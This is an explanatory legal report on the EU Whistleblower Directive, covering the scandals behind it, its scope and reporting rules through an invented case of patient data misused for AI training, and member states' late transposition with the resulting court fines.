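# The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937): Design, National Transposition and Application to AI

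## The scandals behind the Directive and the breaches it covers

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires European Union (EU) member states to protect people who learn through their work of breaches in certain areas of EU law and report them. A directive binds member states to a result and mostly takes effect through their own laws, whereas a regulation, the EU's other main kind of legislation, applies in every state as it stands. An engineer in Lyon who reports a breach will therefore usually rely on a French statute rather than the EU text. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to write the Directive into national law, a process called transposition. The Directive sets minimum standards, so a state may protect more kinds of report than it requires, but not fewer.

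The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the law on 23 April 2018. The paper that went with the proposal, the European Commission's *Strengthening whistleblower protection at EU level* (2018), opens with a list of scandals: LuxLeaks, the Panama and Paradise Papers, Dieselgate, Cambridge Analytica. The argument that follows is mostly about enforcement. Outsiders have trouble seeing many breaches of EU law, and the insiders who do see them often keep quiet because they expect to pay for speaking. The Commission cited a survey of more than 10,000 workers in 13 countries, in which 33% had observed misconduct, 59% of those had reported it, and 36% of those who reported suffered retaliation. That comes to about seven in every hundred workers surveyed. (Industry paid for the survey, as the Commission noted in a footnote.)

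National laws protected whistleblowers unevenly. Only ten EU countries had a comprehensive whistleblower law, according to the European Commission's *Whistleblower protection* (2018), a fact sheet from the same month. The others protected only public servants, or covered only certain sectors or kinds of wrongdoing. The Commission argued that the EU should act because gaps in one country's protection harm other countries. LuxLeaks is the easiest example to follow.

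### LuxLeaks

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights judgment that ended the affair, gives the fullest account of it. Luxembourg's tax authorities agreed in advance how they would tax a company's future transactions. The audit and advisory firm PwC obtained these agreements for multinational clients, who could then move income between group companies and pay an effective tax rate well below the statutory one.

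Antoine Deltour, an auditor at PwC, copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents on 13 October 2010, the day before he left the firm. They included 538 files of tax agreements. In the summer of 2011 he gave the agreements to a journalist who had asked for them, and in May 2012 the French television programme *Cash Investigation* showed some on screen. Raphaël Halet, who still worked at PwC, saw the programme and wrote to the same journalist ten days later. Late that year he passed on sixteen more documents, fourteen of them clients' tax returns, through the drafts folder of an email account they shared. The affair became known as LuxLeaks only in November 2014, when the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists put some 28,000 pages online.

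PwC dismissed Halet that December, after a settlement that let the firm register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. PwC had also filed a criminal complaint. In June 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted Deltour and Halet of theft from their employer, fraudulent access to a computer system and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences. Deltour received a twelve-month suspended prison sentence and a €1,500 fine, and Halet received a nine-month suspended sentence and a €1,000 fine. The court acquitted the journalist.

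The two cases had different outcomes on appeal. Neither of Luxembourg's two whistleblower provisions applied, so the judges turned to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. In March 2017 they accepted that Deltour had acted as a whistleblower when he handed over the files, but not when he took them. Luxembourg's highest court rejected that distinction in January 2018, because a defence that did not also cover taking the files would protect nobody. In May 2018, three weeks after the Commission published its proposal, the appeal court acquitted Deltour of all charges relating to the tax files. His conviction for also copying some internal training documents stood, but the court suspended the pronouncement of any sentence.

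Halet did worse on appeal. The judges accepted his good faith and agreed that the media had been his only realistic outlet. But they thought the tax returns added nothing essential or new to what Deltour had already revealed, and that the harm to PwC therefore weighed more. They dropped the prison term and kept the fine.

Halet took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention and is not an EU body. Since a 2008 case, *Guja v. Moldova*, that court has weighed six things: whether the person had other channels, whether the information was authentic, whether the person acted in good faith, how far the public interest called for disclosure, what harm the disclosure did, and how severe the punishment was. A seven-judge Chamber ruled against Halet in 2021. On 14 February 2023 the Grand Chamber reversed the decision by twelve votes to five and awarded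 him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, note how far this departs from both earlier rulings.

The Grand Chamber found that the Luxembourg courts had misjudged both the public interest in the disclosure and the harm it caused. They had defined the public interest too narrowly: a public debate can go on for years, someone may have to raise the alarm several times before anything changes, and any taxpayer can understand a famous company's tax return. They had also counted only the harm to PwC, without measuring it, when they should have added the harm to PwC's clients and the public interest in professional secrecy and in punishing theft. Even with those added, the majority held that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm. It also ranked information by the public interest in disclosing it, with unlawful conduct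 first, then legal but reprehensible conduct, then information that merely sparks a debate about whether the public is being harmed. Four dissenting judges objected that almost anything fits the last category, including a politician's bank balance. They have a point about legal certainty, since Halet learned whether the law protected him more than ten years after he sent the documents.

### Cambridge Analytica

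Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that in 2014 wanted data on American voters. *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes what the firm did. At the time, Facebook let some apps collect data on their users and those users' friends, unless their privacy settings prevented it. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had such an app. A survey company recruited about 320,000 people, for less than a dollar each, to take the app's personality test, and Facebook estimated that the app accessed the data of some 87 million people. Kogan's company used the data to predict how people would vote and passed the predictions to Cambridge Analytica, which used them to build its own models for targeting voters in the United States.

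Christopher Wylie had helped to build this. The regulator saw evidence that he helped arrange the contacts with Kogan and overhaul the app. In March 2018 he told the story to the *Observer* and the *New York Times*. Meyer (2018), in *Why Facebook Suspended the Accounts of the Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower*, reported that Facebook then suspended his Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that Cambridge Analytica insisted he had been a contractor, not an employee. Wylie was also breaking a non-disclosure agreement and risked a lawsuit, according to the journalist's account quoted in Boing Boing (2018).

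Cambridge Analytica went into administration that May. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concluded that the company had processed people's data without any lawful basis and said it would have imposed a substantial fine if the company had not been in administration. It fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed. *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence* (2020), the regulator's closing letter to Parliament, adds that a court fined Cambridge Analytica's parent business £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice and that one of its directors, Alexander Nix, is barred from running a company for seven years.

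The newspaper stories about Cambridge Analytica came out only five weeks before the Commission's proposal, so they can hardly have prompted it. The European Parliament had been asking for a law since January 2017. The scandal gave the Commission a new and useful example because it concerned personal data, whereas most of the earlier scandals had concerned money.

### From proposal to adopted law

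The Commission wanted people to report in a fixed order. Georgiadou, writing from inside the Commission, described it in *The European Commission's Proposal for Strengthening Whistleblower Protection*. A worker would normally go to the employer first, to the authorities only if the internal channel was missing or did not work, and to the public as a last resort. People who were not employees could skip the first step, as could anyone with reason to think it would fail, for instance because senior managers were involved or retaliation was likely. Georgiadou argued that this order gets the information to the people who can fix the problem fastest and lowers firms' risk of unjustified damage to their reputation.

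Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, then had to agree on a text, and the compulsory first step became a central dispute. The trouble with it lies in the exceptions. A worker would have had to judge beforehand whether one applied, and a court would have tested that judgment only later, probably after a dismissal. Someone who guessed wrong could have lost protection for telling the truth to the proper authority. It is also doubtful how much the compulsion would have achieved, since most whistleblowers report internally anyway, as the European Union's legislators themselves acknowledge in recital 33. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. They guide its interpretation but create no rights themselves.)

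The adopted Directive does not require people to report internally first. Article 10 allows them to report directly to an authority. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reporting first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Going to the press remained subject to conditions. Parliament approved the text on 16 April 2019 and the Council on 7 October, and the Directive is dated 23 October 2019.

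### What counts as a breach

The Directive protects reports of wrongdoing only if they concern a subject within its material scope, which Article 2 defines in three parts.

The first and longest part consists of ten areas:

- public procurement
- financial services, and the prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing
- the safety of products and their compliance with EU rules
- the safety of transport
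- the environment
- nuclear safety and protection against radiation
- the safety of food and animal feed, and the health and welfare of animals
- public health
- the protection of consumers
- privacy, personal data, and the security of network and information systems

A breach in one of these areas is covered only if it also falls within one of the EU acts listed for that area in the Annex at the end of the Directive.

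The second part covers breaches that affect the EU's financial interests, such as fraud against its budget. The third covers breaches relating to the internal market, including breaches of the rules on competition and State aid (public subsidy that favours particular firms), and certain breaches and abuses of corporate tax law. Neither part depends on the Annex, which makes the third hard to delimit, because much of EU law exists to make the internal market work. States may extend protection to other subjects. The Directive leaves national security to them and does not affect the rules on classified information or on the confidentiality owed by lawyers and doctors.

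Article 5 then defines a breach as an act or omission that either is unlawful and relates to the EU acts and areas in Article 2, or defeats the object or purpose of the rules in those acts and areas. The second part covers what EU case law calls abusive practices, meaning conduct that follows the letter of a rule but frustrates its purpose.

Protected information includes reasonable suspicions about breaches that have occurred or "are very likely to occur", and about attempts to conceal them. An engineer who learns that the firm will ship a product next month with a falsified safety test can therefore report it before the shipment. Under recital 43, unsubstantiated rumours and information that is already fully public are not covered. A person who misunderstands the law does not automatically lose protection, because Article 6 requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information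 was true and that it fell within the Directive's scope.

Under recital 19, the Annex covers more than the acts it lists. If a listed act defines its scope by referring to other acts listed in its own annexes, those acts are covered too. So are the national and EU measures that implement a listed act. If the EU amends or replaces a listed act, the Annex's reference is to the new version.

Product safety illustrates the first and third rules. For particular kinds of product, recital 8 refers to the EU laws listed in Annexes I and II of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance. That one reference brings in many separate laws, including those on toys and lifts. For consumer products in general, the recital names Directive 2001/95/EC on general product safety, which the EU replaced with Regulation (EU) 2023/988, applicable since 13 December 2024. A worker who reports a breach of the new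 regulation is covered because it replaced the old directive, so the Annex did not have to be rewritten. The Whistleblower Directive's consolidated text of 30 December 2024 lists six amending acts, and the new regulation is not one of them.

An act with no predecessor is not covered automatically. Legislators have to add it to the Directive's Annex, as they did with the Digital Markets Act of 2022, or state in the act itself that the Directive applies, as they did in Article 87 of the AI Act.

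### The two scandals under the adopted text

If an employee in Luxembourg leaked the LuxLeaks files today, the obvious provision to rely on would be the tax clause in Article 2. It covers acts that breach corporate tax rules and arrangements that aim at a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of "the applicable corporate tax law". The first part would be of little use, because the practices were legal in Luxembourg, as the European Court of Human Rights observed. The second part seems to fit the case better, but it is hard to argue that an arrangement defeats the purpose of a tax law when the authority in charge of that law approved it, as Luxembourg's tax administration had. The purpose of French tax law might count where the profits had left France, but the clause does not settle which country's law is "applicable", and the Directive harmonises no tax rules that could serve as a common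 standard.

State aid rules look like the safer basis for protection. After the leaks, the Commission opened investigations into whether some of the agreements gave companies unlawful aid, and an employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that there was a breach. This basis would help Deltour, who held the agreements themselves, more than Halet, who leaked tax returns that did not illustrate the agreements, at least in the view of the Luxembourg appeal judges.

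The Directive is therefore narrower than the Convention in one respect that was important in Halet's case. He won in Strasbourg without showing that anybody had broken or abused a rule, but under the Directive he would have needed a breach, or reasonable grounds to believe there was one. In other respects he would have been better off under the Directive. The Strasbourg court examines a whistleblower's motives, whereas under recital 32 of the Directive they are irrelevant. Under recital 27, people bound by professional secrecy rules, such as auditors, can still be protected if the information they disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach.

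Both men would still face two obstacles. The courts convicted them of theft and fraudulent access, and the Directive does not lift liability for obtaining information if obtaining it was a crime in its own right. Both also went straight to a journalist, which the Directive protects only in limited circumstances. Their best argument on this second point would be that the Luxembourg authorities had approved the practice and so could not be expected to act on a report.

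Cambridge Analytica falls more easily within the Directive's scope. Personal data is one of the ten areas covered, the Annex lists the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the Information Commissioner's Office found the processing unlawful. Data protection law applied even though most of the people affected were American, because a British company had processed the data in Britain. Article 4 would cover Wylie whether he was an employee or a contractor, which is disputed, and it also covers people who have left the job.

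The first difficulty is the place of work. The United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020 and stopped applying EU law at the end of that year, almost a year before the transposition deadline, so it never had to write the Directive into its law. A consultant who exposed the same conduct from a London office today would depend on British law alone, while the Directive's rules would apply through Irish law to a consultant in Dublin.

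Even in Dublin, reporting the breach would not excuse Wylie's own part in the harvesting. Facebook's closing of his accounts would not easily count as retaliation, because the detriment must occur in a work-related context and Wylie had never worked for Facebook. The Commission meant to protect people against threats like the non-disclosure agreement, but only if they use the channels the Directive allows. A direct report to the data protection regulator would have qualified without further conditions. Wylie went to the newspapers instead, when the British regulator had already been investigating political uses of personal data for ten months, which would make it harder to argue that the official route was unavailable.

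## How a report is made and how the reporting person is protected

This section uses an invented case. An engineer works for a company of 300 people that makes software for reading medical scans. In February 2026 she finds that her team has trained the product on patient records that a hospital had supplied only so that the company could repair its systems. Nobody asked for the patients' consent, and she can find no other legal basis for the use. That would breach the General Data Protection Regulation, which the Directive's Annex lists. She lives in a member state whose law copies the Directive exactly.

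### Who qualifies, and on what belief

Article 4 of the Directive protects employees, and also freelancers such as a data labeller, unpaid trainees, shareholders, board members and suppliers' technicians. It covers former employees who learned of a breach before leaving and job applicants who heard about one at an interview. Protection against retaliation extends to a colleague who helps the reporting person in confidence (a "facilitator"), to relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and to any company the reporting person owns.

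The Directive would not protect a patient who discovered the same misuse. According to recital 36, people need this protection when they depend for their living on those they report, and a patient does not. The position of the compliance officer who receives the engineer's report is less clear. NEIWA (2026), the network of Europe's national whistleblowing authorities, complains that staff who handle internal reports have no specific protection, although an employer may resent an honest investigation as much as the report that started it.

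Under Article 6, her protection depends on what she had reasonable grounds to believe when she reported. She has read the hospital contract and seen the records in the training folder, which should be enough. If it emerges that the hospital had signed a second agreement that made the use lawful, she keeps her protection because she made an honest mistake. She would lose it if she had known of that agreement and left it out to mislead. Her motive doesn't affect her protection, even if she is also angry about a missed promotion.

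Some of NEIWA's members want whoever receives a report to first check, as a further condition for protection, that it contains enough substance to support a suspicion. This would spare recipients some poorly supported complaints, but the engineer would find out whether she was protected only after taking the risk of reporting. Other members want the EU to rule out extra conditions altogether.

### The internal report

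The company must have an internal reporting channel because it has at least 50 workers. Smaller private firms generally do not need one unless they fall under certain EU rules, chiefly on financial services and money laundering, or they do risky work and the state decides to include them. Firms with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports. Public bodies need a channel too, though states may exempt those with fewer than 50 workers and municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. An engineer at a twenty-person start-up with no channel would go straight to an authority and have the same protection.

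The channel can be a web form, a telephone line or a letter box, and the company may pay an outside firm to run it. The engineer can ask for an in-person meeting. An impartial person or department must follow up the report. Under recital 56, in smaller organisations this may be someone who also has another job, such as the privacy officer. In this case, the privacy officer would not be impartial if they had approved the training data.

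If a worker reports to her company on 2 March 2026, the company must acknowledge the report within seven days, by 9 March. It must then give her feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, so if it acknowledges the report on 4 March, feedback is due by 4 June. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months run from the end of the seven days, and feedback is due by 9 June.

To give "feedback", the company has to tell her what it has done or intends to do, and why. It does not need to have stopped the breach or finished its inquiry by 9 June. Under recital 58, it can answer that it is still deciding what to do, provided it also tells her what further feedback to expect.

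Telling a manager first, as many people would have done, is riskier than it looks, because Article 6 protects those who report internally "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the formal channels. Members of NEIWA warn that an informal conversation with a manager may not count. If the engineer had spoken to her manager on 23 February and he had taken her off the project that Friday, she might have had no claim under the Directive. She should use the official channel and keep the acknowledgement.

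Only the staff authorised to handle the report may know who made it, unless the reporting person expressly consents. Article 16 also protects any information from which others could work out her identity. If perhaps six people in a company can open the training folder, a memo that mentions "a concern from someone with access to the data" would come close to identifying her. The law can require disclosure in an investigation or a court case, for instance so that an accused manager can prepare a defence, but she must normally be told beforehand.

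A reporting person can try to stay anonymous, but the Directive lets member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. If someone identifies an anonymous reporter and retaliates, the reporter has the same protection as someone who reported by name, though it may be harder to prove who made the report.

### Whether to tell the employer first

The engineer did not have to begin with the company, although states must encourage people to do so.

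There is a good practical case for reporting internally. The company can stop using the records the same afternoon, whereas an authority must first establish from outside what happened. If one team misread a contract, an internal report is probably the quickest way to protect the patients. According to Recital 47, the habit of reporting internally also helps organisations correct themselves.

The case against reporting internally is strongest when the misuse was deliberate, because an internal report would warn the people who approved it, and they control the logs that could prove it. Recital 62 lists the involvement of the person ultimately responsible and the risk that evidence will disappear as reasons to prefer reporting to an authority. NEIWA argues that too much emphasis on internal channels can deter people from reporting or delay the exposure of serious wrongdoing. Most whistleblowers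 report internally anyway, but that does not settle the question because it does not show how reporting turned out for them.

The adopted rule seems about right, as long as people understand it. A staff handbook can easily make encouragement sound like a duty. Article 9 reduces this risk somewhat by requiring the company to give its workers clear information on how to report to the authorities.

### The external report

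Suppose the company replies on 9 June that it has found no problem, and gives no reasons. On 15 June the engineer reports to the competent authority. In Denmark this could be the data protection agency, which runs an external channel under the whistleblower law, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups. Other states may choose a different regulator, an ombudsman or an anti-corruption body. If she picks the wrong authority, it must securely forward her report to the right one and tell her. People who report to EU bodies get the same protection as those who report to a national authority, which will matter for reports to the AI Office.

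The authority must acknowledge her report by 22 June, unless she has asked it not to or it has reason to think that doing so would expose her identity. It then has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Article 11 does not specify when this period starts. If it started with an acknowledgement on 22 June, as it would for an internal report, it would end on 22 September, or on 22 December in justified cases. The authority must also tell her the final outcome of any investigation, which may come much later.

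The Directive is less specific about how much work the authority must do than about how fast it must answer. The authority has to follow up "diligently", but the Directive defines follow-up to include actions ranging from prosecution to closing the file. Members of NEIWA find this definition so broad that almost anything an authority does after receiving a report would qualify. States may also let authorities close a case if the breach is clearly minor, or if the report repeats an earlier one without adding anything meaningful. The authority must then give the engineer its reasons, and under recital 103 she can ask a court to review the decision.

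### Going public

The Directive protects people who go to the press only if they meet a condition in Article 15. The ordinary route is to report to the authority first, with or without an earlier internal report, and to publish only if no appropriate action follows in time. If the engineer had called a newspaper on 10 June, she would therefore have needed a ground beyond the company's poor answer of 9 June.

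This route requires that "no appropriate action was taken", which under recital 79 is judged by objective criteria, whereas elsewhere in the Directive the test is what the person reasonably believed. Suppose the authority writes in September that it considers the breach clearly minor and has closed the case. The engineer may honestly think this absurd, but under the same recital such a decision may be appropriate, so she would risk losing protection if she published.

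She can go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. Past misuse of records would be a weak basis for going public. Her position would be stronger if the company were about to release a product from which users could extract patients' details, because the details could not be made private again.

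A reporting person can also go public directly if she has reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed. The Directive gives the examples of an authority that colludes with the wrongdoer and evidence that may be destroyed. Article 15 does not apply where a state has its own system for protecting disclosures to the press.

Besides disclosures to newspapers, public disclosure can include posts on social media and disclosures to elected officials, campaign groups and trade unions, all of which Recital 45 mentions. Even an email to a member of parliament might therefore have to meet these conditions. Asking a union for advice is treated differently, because the Directive does not affect national rules on such consultations.

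### The dismissal

The engineer does not go public. In July the authority asks the company for its training logs, and on 3 August the company dismisses her for poor performance.

Transparency International's *Whistleblower protection in 2026* (2026) states that a whistleblower can be fired even where the law forbids it. The Directive changes the court case that follows. Under Article 21(5), the engineer has to establish that she made a report and that she suffered a detriment. The acknowledgement of 9 March and the dismissal letter should be enough. The court must then presume that the company dismissed her because of the report, unless the company proves otherwise. Without that presumption, she would have to prove her employer's motive using documents that the employer holds.

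The directive is less clear about exactly what the company must prove. Article 21(5) requires "duly justified grounds", while under Recital 93 the company should show that the dismissal was not linked in any way to the report. The two tests could give different results if her work really had slipped and her manager was also furious about the report. The poor work might be enough to justify the dismissal under the article's wording, but the company would lose under the recital's test. *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024), the European Commission's review of national laws, follows the recital, but a recital cannot override an article. The stricter test fits the directive's purpose better, since most employers can find some fault in an employee's record if they look.

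Written warnings from before 2 March would help the company, as would proof that the manager who dismissed her did not know about the report. The confidentiality rules can therefore weaken her case, because the better the company has kept her identity secret, the more believable it is that the manager did not know.

Article 19 covers many forms of retaliation besides dismissal, including demotion, withheld training, a bad reference, ostracism, harm to reputation on social media, blacklisting across an industry and referral to a psychiatrist. It also covers threats and attempts. The presumption helps less in subtler cases. If colleagues stop inviting the engineer to meetings, she must first persuade a court that she has suffered a detriment. NEIWA reports that lost opportunities and stalled careers are particularly hard to prove.

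### Documents and trade secrets

The company might also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or revealing trade secrets. Article 21 gives her immunity if she had reasonable grounds to believe that what she disclosed was necessary to reveal the breach. The hospital contract and the access logs plainly qualify, even if they show how the company trains its models. The full source code probably does not, since the authority can understand the misuse without it. The immunity also covers breaches of data protection rules, but she should be careful with the patients' records, since a short sample with the names removed might prove the misuse just as well. If the company sues, it must prove that she does not meet the conditions (recital 97).

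A separate rule covers how the reporting person obtained the documents. She may copy files that she can lawfully open, even if her contract forbids it. Under recital 92, she also has immunity for reading a colleague's emails or files outside her normal work, as long as this raises only civil, administrative or employment liability. The immunity does not apply if obtaining the information was a "self-standing criminal offence", for which the recital gives trespassing and hacking as examples. National criminal law then governs her liability.

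The meaning of "self-standing" is uncertain. The European Commission reads it as covering only offences that were unrelated to the report or not necessary to reveal the breach. On that reading, an engineer who broke into the legal department's server because the only proof was there might escape liability. The recital suggests that she would be liable. Article 21(4) applies the Commission's test to other kinds of liability, so it is doubtful that the legislators meant the same thing by "self-standing". NEIWA's members have pointed out the conflict with the recital and asked for a definition. They also mention secret audio recordings, a more likely temptation than hacking. Until a court settles the point, the engineer would be wise to use only the access she has been given.

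### Remedies and what is missing

The engineer would still have to pay rent while she waited two years for a judgment. Article 21(6) therefore gives her access to interim relief, such as an order suspending the dismissal until the court decides the case. But this access is "in accordance with national law", and the article sets no deadline. NEIWA calls the lack of effective interim measures a major gap. Some of its members would like whistleblowers to receive an official status as soon as they report. The Directive allows authorities to certify that someone qualifies for protection, as the Defender of Rights does in France, but does not require them to.

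A reporting person who wins her case is entitled to full compensation. Recital 94 mentions lost wages, future loss of income, the cost of changing occupation, legal and medical expenses, and pain and suffering. It also mentions reinstatement, which may matter more. According to Recital 95, large employers may make a practice of paying compensation instead of reinstating people if they are allowed to.

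States must also penalise anyone who retaliates, obstructs a report, brings vexatious proceedings or reveals a reporting person's identity. The Directive sets no minimum fine, and NEIWA finds that in many states the penalties are too low to deter people or authorities rarely apply them. People who knowingly report false information face penalties too.

Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the engineer's rights, including an arbitration clause signed before a dispute. A severance deal that forbade her to speak to the authority would not bind her on that point. It is less clear whether she could validly settle the dismissal claim itself for money. Read literally, "any agreement" would include a settlement, but preventing her from settling would not obviously help her.

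The Directive offers no reward for reporting, so the engineer can at best end up where she would have been if she had said nothing. It also does not cover registered informants who report to enforcement authorities for payment, because separate procedures apply to them.

The engineer may well end up worse off, because little of the support she needs is guaranteed. Member states must provide free and independent advice. They must also provide legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases, under the conditions of existing EU law. Her claim against an employer in her own country is neither criminal nor cross-border, so any legal aid depends on national law. Financial and psychological support are optional, and the European Commission found that only a few states had provided for financial support. In the Commission's 2017 consultation, which the EESC cites, 85% of respondents thought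 that workers rarely or very rarely report threats to the public, because they fear the legal and financial consequences. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but the engineer's position in September suggests that such fears are reasonable. NEIWA wants interim payments for whistleblowers who lose their income. Some states already fund financial support from penalties, and NEIWA reports positive feedback.

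## How member states transposed the Directive

All 27 member states have now passed a whistleblower law, but none fully complied with the Directive in April 2026, according to *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) by the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a civil society tracker. The example of the engineer assumed a national law that copied the Directive exactly, which no member state has.

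Most of the laws were also late. States had until 17 December 2021 to transpose nearly all of the Directive, and until 17 December 2023 to require private firms with 50 to 249 workers to set up internal channels. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden notified complete laws by the first deadline. Eight states followed in 2022 and thirteen in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), its review of how well national laws conform to the Directive. Estonia and Poland missed both deadlines. According to Nowers's *Conformity Check*, the last state legislated only a few weeks before July 2024.

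### How the Commission pursues a late state

The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that fails to transpose a directive, and it did so against the other 24 states in January 2022. The German case shows the steps, with dates taken from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2025).

On 27 January 2022 the Commission sent Germany a letter of formal notice, which sets out the complaint and invites a reply. Germany answered that it was preparing a law. On 15 July the Commission sent a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply within two months, and later extended the deadline to 15 December. Germany still had no law by then, and on 14 March 2023 the Commission took the country to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. It also referred Czechia, Estonia, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland to the Court that month.

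The Court judges the situation as it stood at the deadline set in the reasoned opinion. A state that legislates a week later still loses, although it will probably pay less. Germany cited its 2021 election, the upper house's rejection of the first bill and the cost to firms, and Estonia also cited an election. The Court replied that states cannot plead internal difficulties and had been given two years to transpose the Directive.

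The first judgment against a state normally only establishes the breach, and the Commission must bring a second action for penalties if the state still does not comply. Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union removes the need for a second action where a state has failed to notify its transposing laws. The Commission can then ask in the first action for a lump sum covering the delay so far, a daily payment for any further delay, or both. The Court may not impose more than the Commission requests.

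### The six judgments

Poland was the first member state to lose in court over its failure to transpose the Directive, on 25 April 2024. It had promised its law for January 2023 and then for August 2023, and still had none when the written pleadings closed. It blamed the pandemic and the arrival of refugees from Ukraine. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that both were beyond Poland's control, but found that they could have affected the law only indirectly and that Poland should have raised the problem in good time. It ordered Poland to pay a lump sum of €7 million, plus €40,000 for each day the failure continued after the judgment.

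The other five states lost their cases on 6 March 2025. Their penalties, listed below, are as reported in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of that day, *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025).

| State | Lump sum | Daily penalty if the failure continued after judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €34,000,000 | none |
| Poland | €7,000,000 | €40,000 |
| Czechia | €2,300,000 | none |
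| Hungary | €1,750,000 | none |
| Estonia | €500,000 | €1,500 |
| Luxembourg | €375,000 | none |

The lump sums total €45.9 million. Nowers (2026), in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, puts the fines at "over 3.8 million Euros", which is far too low.

Estonia may never have owed the daily penalty. Its law came into force in September 2024, six months before the judgment, so it would have owed the penalty only if that law was incomplete. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor nevertheless described the daily fines as continuing.

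Germany's sum is the largest mainly because it has the largest economy. The Commission calculated each lump sum by multiplying €1,000 by a coefficient for seriousness, a factor for the state's ability to pay, and the number of days. It gave every complete failure to transpose a 10 on a seriousness scale of 1 to 20. The factor for ability to pay combined a state's GDP and population, each compared with the EU average, with GDP counting twice as much as population. This factor was 6.16 for Germany and 0.06 for Estonia, so the Commission requested €61,600 per day of complete failure from Germany and €600 from Estonia.

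The German federal law took effect on 2 July 2023, after 561 days of delay, for which the Commission requested €34,557,600. Transposition was still incomplete, because Germany's regional parliaments are responsible for internal channels in municipalities, and twelve of the sixteen regions lacked the necessary rules. Germany argued that municipal staff could use the external channels. The Court disagreed, since the Directive requires internal channels even where external ones are available. For the remaining 382 days, the Commission lowered the coefficient to 1, which added €2,353,120 and brought the request to about €36.9 million.

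The Court objected to two parts of this method. An automatic 10 does not reflect how much harm a particular failure does, and population is a poor guide to what a state can pay, so the Court relied on GDP averaged over three years. Germany still paid only about 8% less than the Commission had asked for. The Court judged for itself that failing to transpose this directive was particularly serious, because people who know of breaches are unlikely to report them without protection. Leaving out population also does not help a country that is richer than the average.

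Estonia did better. A fine of €600 a day from the deadline to the judgment would have come to about €700,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave Estonia some credit for existing protections scattered through its employment, anti-corruption and financial laws, but still found that their lack of clarity hindered effective protection. It gave no credit for a clean record. In both cases, the Court listed its considerations and set a round sum without showing how it reached it, so a government can calculate only the maximum fine in advance.

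Luxembourg transposed the Directive 516 days late, according to Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive*. Germany's federal law came only six weeks later, yet Germany paid about 90 times as much.

### What the national laws get wrong

For someone deciding whether to report, the content of the law matters more than its date of adoption. In its 2024 review, the Commission, with help from outside researchers, compared the Directive with the main provisions of the laws in the 24 states that had declared complete transposition by 17 December 2023. It did not examine how the laws worked in practice, because most were too new. It rarely named the states at fault, writing "several" or "roughly half" instead, so a worker cannot use the review to look up her own country.

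Many of the faults could have left the engineer without protection. Several states required people to report internally first, or allowed direct external reports only in certain circumstances, which restored a rule the EU's legislators had dropped. A few appeared to take motives into account. Several weakened the presumption that a dismissal was retaliation, for instance by requiring the reporting person to first show some evidence linking it to the report, and one state applied the presumption for only two years. Roughly half transposed the immunity for obtaining documents incorrectly, mostly by omitting the word "self-standing". Without that word, the engineer could lose the immunity over a minor offence committed only to obtain the evidence.

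Other faults narrow what people can report. Several states left out conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it, so the best argument for protecting the LuxLeaks leakers under the tax clause would fail there. Several omitted the acts the EU added to the Annex after 2019, which suggests that newer laws such as the AI Act may also be left out. The Commission also found problems with how about half the states treated national security. Some excluded all classified information, even when it concerned matters such as public procurement, and a few excluded whole groups of people, such as military personnel.

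Nowers, who works for the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, summarises three further studies published in early 2026. *Raising the Floor*, by the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network, two groups that support whistleblowers, scored all 27 national laws against twenty best-practice standards. Scores ranged from 10 to 18, with an average of 14.2. The Directive itself had scored 16.5 out of 20 in an earlier assessment, so a low score does not prove a breach of EU law.

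The laws did well on who is covered (94.4% compliance), on banning retaliation (90.7%) and on banning gagging clauses (88.9%). They did much worse on remedies for retaliation. Half fell short on full compensation, and 44.4% fell short on interim relief. The engineer would be covered almost everywhere, but in many countries she might run out of money before the judgment. The lowest score, 14.8%, was for protecting people who report wrongdoing as part of their job, a gap that could affect the compliance officer who received her report.

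Transparency International, drawing on 19 national experts, found that courts rarely reinstate whistleblowers and that many national laws copy the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without really shifting the burden to the employer. Penalties ranged from €15 to €1 million across the member states, and authorities seldom imposed them.

For the third study, the VoiceGuard project interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers and psychologists, in six countries. Many described internal channels that existed only on paper. Luxembourg was the exception, with 60% of respondents there feeling protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. The study included so few whistleblowers that a handful of people could account for that difference.

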